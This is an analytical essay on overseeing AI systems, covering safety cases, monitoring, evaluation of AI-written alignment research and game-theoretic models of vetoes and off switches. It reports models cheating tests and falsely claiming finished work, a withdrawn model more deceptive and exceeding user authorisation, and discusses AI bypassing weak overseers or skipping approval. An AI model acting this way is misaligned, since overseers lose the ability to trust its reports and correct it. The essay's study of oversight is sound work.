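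| Training data | Sample the tasks and look for rewards that a model could earn by cheating | How all the data together will change the model |
| Tests of whether a model recognises a test | Repeat them and compare the results with the limit | Whether a model could recognise a test without showing it |

If the monitor caught all of 300 planted examples, the outside body could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like them.

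Training also changes the model during the run, so tests at the start are run on a different model from the one that training produces. OpenAI can try to predict the result from smaller runs. In August, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. But a small run is only a proxy for a large one, and OpenAI cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason AI safety cases are difficult.

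OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. This makes more of the safety case checkable, since an inspector can test whether a network connects to the internet without knowing what the model would do with a connection. This approach still isn't enough by itself, as OpenAI concluded from the attack on Hugging Face.

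杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case and any one of them can veto the training run. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run are also held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee decisions.

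OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He doubted whether the safety case proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out fully would be an enormous improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

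### Would judges notice the flaws that matter?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing alignment research over to AI could lead people to release a dangerous system even if no AI tries to deceive them. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, and one, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented AI debate. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to use stand-in measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the system's behaviour when the stakes are high. These judgments may be systematically wrong.

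They argue that training on human approval would make things worse because it corrects only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check file names.

Current models already misreport difficult work. When developers gave them impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Reviewers can often catch such behaviour now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to become harder to catch as the tasks become more difficult.

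They also worry about how people combine individually sound results. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies then find no sign of this. Each study would certainly find nothing if the model were safe, and would find nothing half the time if it weren't. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies would have found nothing even if the model were dangerous. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. A hundred such studies would still leave it at 2.4%.

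Part of Carlsmith's reply to worries about evaluation is that companies that want AI systems to design products or cure diseases also need to judge work that is hard to check. They will therefore spend heavily on the problem, and alignment researchers can use the results. This is a good reason to expect better tools for checking code, experiments and perhaps scientific arguments. It is a weaker reason to expect good estimates of how a new kind of AI system will behave in a situation it has never faced, since a company can usually learn from a failed product and try again.

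Scientists also correct many errors by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith plans to do as much trial and error as possible on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. The methods that Chen and colleagues reported carried over to larger models, but those models were still far weaker than the future systems in dispute.

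Researchers could measure how often judges miss serious flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team missed many of the errors, approval by human reviewers would be poor evidence that AI-written safety research is sound. If it found nearly all of them, that would support Leike's claim about judging with AI help, at least for the kinds of error the first team thought to hide.

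## What a veto is worth when the check is weak

Even if reviewers missed a third of the serious errors in AI-written research, their approval could still be useful, depending on how many of the proposals they review are bad and how much harm a bad one does.

Suppose a good proposal gains 10, a bad one loses 90, a refusal changes nothing, and 80% of proposals are good. The table shows what happens to 100 proposals under five policies. Two of the policies use imperfect checks, both of which pass 90% of good proposals.

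| Policy | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| Approve what passes a check that also passes 30% of bad proposals | 72 | 6 | +1.8 |
| Approve what passes a check that also passes 60% of bad proposals | 72 | 12 | −3.6 |
| Approve what passes a perfect check | 80 | 0 | +8 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

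The weaker check catches 8 of the 20 bad proposals and passes the other 60%. A veto holder who relied on it would do worse than one who refused every proposal unread. The two would do equally well if the check passed 40% of the bad proposals.

Let p be the chance that a proposal is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Approving is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p exceeds L/(G + L). Here that threshold is 90/100, or 90%. The chance that a proposal is good is 80% if it is unchecked, 86% (72 out of 84) if it passes the weaker check, and 92% (72 out of 78) if it passes the better one, so approval is worthwhile only after the better check. If a bad proposal lost only 50, the threshold would drop to 83%, and passing the weaker check would be enough.

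### Formal and real authority

Many veto holders approve proposals without checking them at all, and economists have studied when this makes sense. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior hires a subordinate to look for a project, and at first all the possible projects look alike. With probability E, the superior finds out what each is worth and picks her favourite, which earns her B. If she doesn't find out, the subordinate does so with probability e and proposes his own favourite. It earns her αB on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. She approves it because it is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

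EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose B is 10, α is 0.6, E is 20% and e is 80%. The superior can expect 2 + 3.84 = 5.84, and the subordinate chooses the project 64% of the time, although she could overrule him every time. If she did more research and raised E to 50%, she could expect 7.4, provided he kept working as hard. But he would get his way less often and so have less reason to look for projects. If e fell to 50%, she could expect only 6.5. Aghion and Tirole suggest that she might therefore build a reputation for overruling him only on important matters.

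They also show that a superior investigates less when she has many subordinates or little time. Deimen and Szalay similarly find that, between two divisions of an organisation, the informed one gets its way whoever has formal authority.

The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can safely approve what she doesn't understand because the subordinate's favourite never loses her money. They note in a footnote that their result depends on this. If one of the possible projects would lose money, and the subordinate can prove what his project is worth, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his isn't the bad one. So an uninformed veto holder should usually say yes if the worst proposal is merely second best. If bad proposals lose 90, she should usually say no unless the proposer supplies evidence.

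### When a veto is worse than no veto

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a superior usually does worse by keeping a veto than by letting a better-informed subordinate decide, unless their interests are extremely far apart. His result concerns decisions about amounts. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates it with its assumptions, which are that every amount on a scale is equally likely to be the right one, the subordinate always wants too much by the same margin, and a veto leads to a fixed outcome.

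Suppose a department knows what budget it needs, somewhere between 0 and 100, and always wants 10 more than that. If the legislature lets it decide, the budget is always 10 too high. Now suppose the legislature keeps a veto, and a refusal sets the budget at 40. If the department asks for what it wants, the legislature can subtract 10 to find what it needs. It would refuse a request for 52, because the department needs 42, and a budget 2 too low is better than one 10 too high. For the same reason, it would refuse every request between 40 and 60. A department that needs 45 and wants 55 would then do better to ask for 60 than to end up with 40. Once departments do this, the legislature can no longer tell what they need from what they request.

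Under Dessein's assumptions, delegation is better whenever the subordinate's bias is no more than a third of the distance from the refusal outcome to the top of the scale. Here that limit is 60/3 = 20 and the department's bias is 10, so the legislature should give up its veto. But if a refusal set the budget at 90, the limit would be 3.3, and the legislature should keep its veto. The department would then get the budget it wants up to a maximum of 90, and the average squared error would be about 87, compared with 100 under delegation. Mylovanov shows that in this setting, a veto holder who can choose in advance what a refusal leads to can do as well with a veto as with any other arrangement without payments.

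A decision to approve or reject a single project works differently. In *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014), the veto holder has no evidence of their own and hears only an adviser's recommendation. The adviser shares the veto holder's gains and losses but also gets a bonus if an approved project turns out to be good. Suppose a good project gains 10, a bad one loses 90, and 80% of projects are good. An adviser with no bonus recommends projects with at least a 90% chance of being good, as the veto holder would, while one with a bonus of 10 recommends anything above 82%. In the simplest version of the model, where the adviser's evidence ranges from uninformative to conclusive, the adviser with no bonus is worth about 2.5 per proposal and the one with a bonus of 10 about 1.8. At a bonus of 26 the advice is worth nothing, and at any higher bonus the veto holder should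 ignore it and reject every project.

Unlike Dessein's superior, this veto holder never does worse by keeping the right to refuse. Dessein's warning about keeping a veto therefore matters more when the decision is how many bonds to buy than when a regulator can only approve or reject a medicine.

A veto can also discourage bad proposals before anyone submits them. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) shows that a veto beats delegation, however far the two sides' interests differ, if the veto leads the subordinate to drop low-quality proposals. Suppose the check that passes 60% of bad proposals also persuades half of the people with bad proposals not to submit them. It then lets through 6 bad proposals instead of 12, which is as good as the better check. This works only if proposers know that their proposals are bad and lose something when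 they are refused. An AI agent that can try 150 methods with almost no effort may not be discouraged.

### The off-switch game

A veto also works only if the proposer submits to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to submit. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to let it go ahead. The robot wants whatever is good for the human, but may not know whether its plan is good.

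If the robot already knows the plan's value, it gains nothing by waiting, because the human can at best make the choice the robot would have made. A good judge is useful when the robot is unsure. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90. Acting at once is worth 5 on average. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 9.5, because the human stops the plan if it is bad. Even a human who approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones makes waiting worth 7.2.

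But once the robot is more than about 98% sure, this human's mistakes do more harm than the veto prevents, and the robot does better by acting at once. A well-meaning machine can therefore bypass a weak veto holder if it is confident enough, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

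| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even when the AI wants exactly what the person wants, and the person makes no mistakes, the best arrangement has the AI sometimes act without giving the person a chance to veto.

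Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always wait without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a few messages can make the AI wait less often. They assume that waiting carries no penalty and that there is only one decision.

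These results depend on the AI and the person having the same goals. If their goals differ, the AI may skip approval to avoid a refusal, and a person who sees less than the AI will find it hard to tell whether it did so. A veto holder who is unsure of a proposer's goals therefore can't treat the proposer's greater knowledge as a reason to let it go ahead.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions in which an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a human with limited attention chooses whether to trust it or step in. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the human didn't know where the AI was trying to go and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The AI learned to ask near lava and reached its goal without touching any. Such a limited overseer was enough because the danger was visible one step ahead. The paper's guarantee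 that more freedom for the AI won't hurt the human holds only if the designer sets up both sides' incentives in a particular way.

### The cost of refusing

Weak checks can matter even when a veto holder can refuse whatever it can't check, because refusing a proposal means keeping the present course, which may be getting worse. In the first example, the veto holder loses nothing by refusing, because a refusal always yields 0.

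Suppose the present course loses C. The veto holder should approve a proposal when its chance of being good exceeds (L − C)/(G + L). If C is 5, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. A proposal that passes the weaker check has an 86% chance of being good, so the veto holder should approve it. Approving only what passes loses 4.4 on average, while refusing everything loses 5. If C is 20, the threshold is 70%, and even approving every proposal unread is better than refusing them all.

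Refusals that would have been sensible for a mild disease harmed the AIDS patients who died before new drugs reached them. A refusal may also fail to stop what was refused. For example, a Chinese company that can't buy chips from Nvidia may buy them from Huawei.

C is also a claim about the future, and often no easier to check than the proposal. The proposer also gains by exaggerating C, because a high C lowers the standard. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate whose project would be bad for the superior might submit it late to give the superior less time to investigate. If superiors expect this, a late proposal is a reason to look harder. A veto holder should therefore ask for evidence of an emergency separately from evidence for the remedy, and be suspicious if the proposer could have asked months earlier.

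### Ways to make a proposal easier to judge

Veto holders can often improve on a plain yes or no by changing what they are asked to approve. A small trial limits the loss while they find out more. Suppose the veto holder first approves a tenth of each proposal, so that a good one gains 1 and a bad one loses 9, and approves the rest only if the trial goes well. If the trial always reveals which proposals are bad, this gains an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 6.2 per proposal, with no other check. If all the good proposals do well but more than 38% of the bad ones also look good in the trial, the veto holder does better to refuse everything.

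Tennessee's preschool programme would have passed a one-year trial, but its early gains later reversed. Trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale. For example, refusing chips to one Chinese company wouldn't have shown how China's whole chip industry would respond to a wider cutoff.

With staged approval, the veto holder must agree again before each further commitment. Bun's developers did something similar when they merged their rewritten program well before releasing it. But the proposer may lose interest in the next check once the first approval has given it most of what it wanted. That may be one reason many confirmatory trials of drugs with accelerated approval ran late. The veto holder has the most leverage before the first approval, so it should require the next test to be under way by then, as the FDA now can.

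Reversible steps reduce the loss from a false pass. If a bad proposal that is later undone loses 30 in total instead of 90, approving everything in the first example gains 2 per proposal instead of losing 10. The Bank of England's emergency bond purchases in 2022 were reversible, and it had sold all the bonds within months. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who lets projects start without approval and can stop them later at some loss to herself. She stops a project only if letting it continue would lose her more, so projects with smaller losses continue.

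The option to cancel also affects which proposals arrive. In *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011), an expert who wants to look knowledgeable recommends a reform, and the person in charge can cancel it after bad early news. Poorly informed experts then recommend reform more often, because if it is cancelled, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. If this lowered the share of good proposals from 80% to 70%, approving everything at a reversal cost of 30 would lose 2 per proposal instead of gaining 2.

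An expiry date makes a policy end unless someone votes to continue it, which helps a busy veto holder who might never get round to repealing it. This sometimes works as intended, as when the US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Inaction also has different effects under two procedures that, according to Mylovanov, the British parliament uses for rules made by ministers. Under one, a rule needs explicit approval, while under the other it becomes law unless parliament rejects it within 40 days.

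But an expiry date guarantees another decision without guaranteeing better evidence. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then, agencies relied on the powers, and much of the evidence about their use was secret. An expiry date should also fall after the important results are due. Five years would have been too short for Tennessee's preschools, since the children would not yet have reached sixth grade.

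Stating predictions in advance makes it harder for a proposer to choose a measure of success afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large US-funded trials on heart disease published before 2000 reported a benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, including the treatment comparison groups received, but the drop is so large that earlier researchers had probably been choosing favourable outcomes.

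The less likely a prediction is to come true for a bad proposal, the stronger the evidence when it does come true. Suppose a prediction comes true for 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. One correct prediction raises the chance that a proposal is good from 80% to 89%, just short of the 90% needed for approval, and a second independent one raises it to 94%. A central bank's policy may lower bond yields as predicted without raising output as promised, so the veto holder should ask for predictions that would probably fail if the policy were bad.

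A veto holder can approve a proposal based on the proposer's record, much as people trust a forecaster with good scores. Suppose that half of all proposers are careful, with 95% of their proposals good, and half are careless, with 65% good. A proposer's first proposal has an 80% chance of being good. After four good proposals in a row, the chance that the next is good is just under 90%, and after five it is 91%, so the veto holder can start approving this proposer's work without a check.

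Relying on a proposer's track record assumes that the next proposal resembles the earlier ones and that the proposer won't behave worse once the veto holder stops checking. It also requires outcomes to be known, and five major policies could take decades to judge. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Earlier versions of the 737 had flown for decades, but the 737 MAX had new software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.
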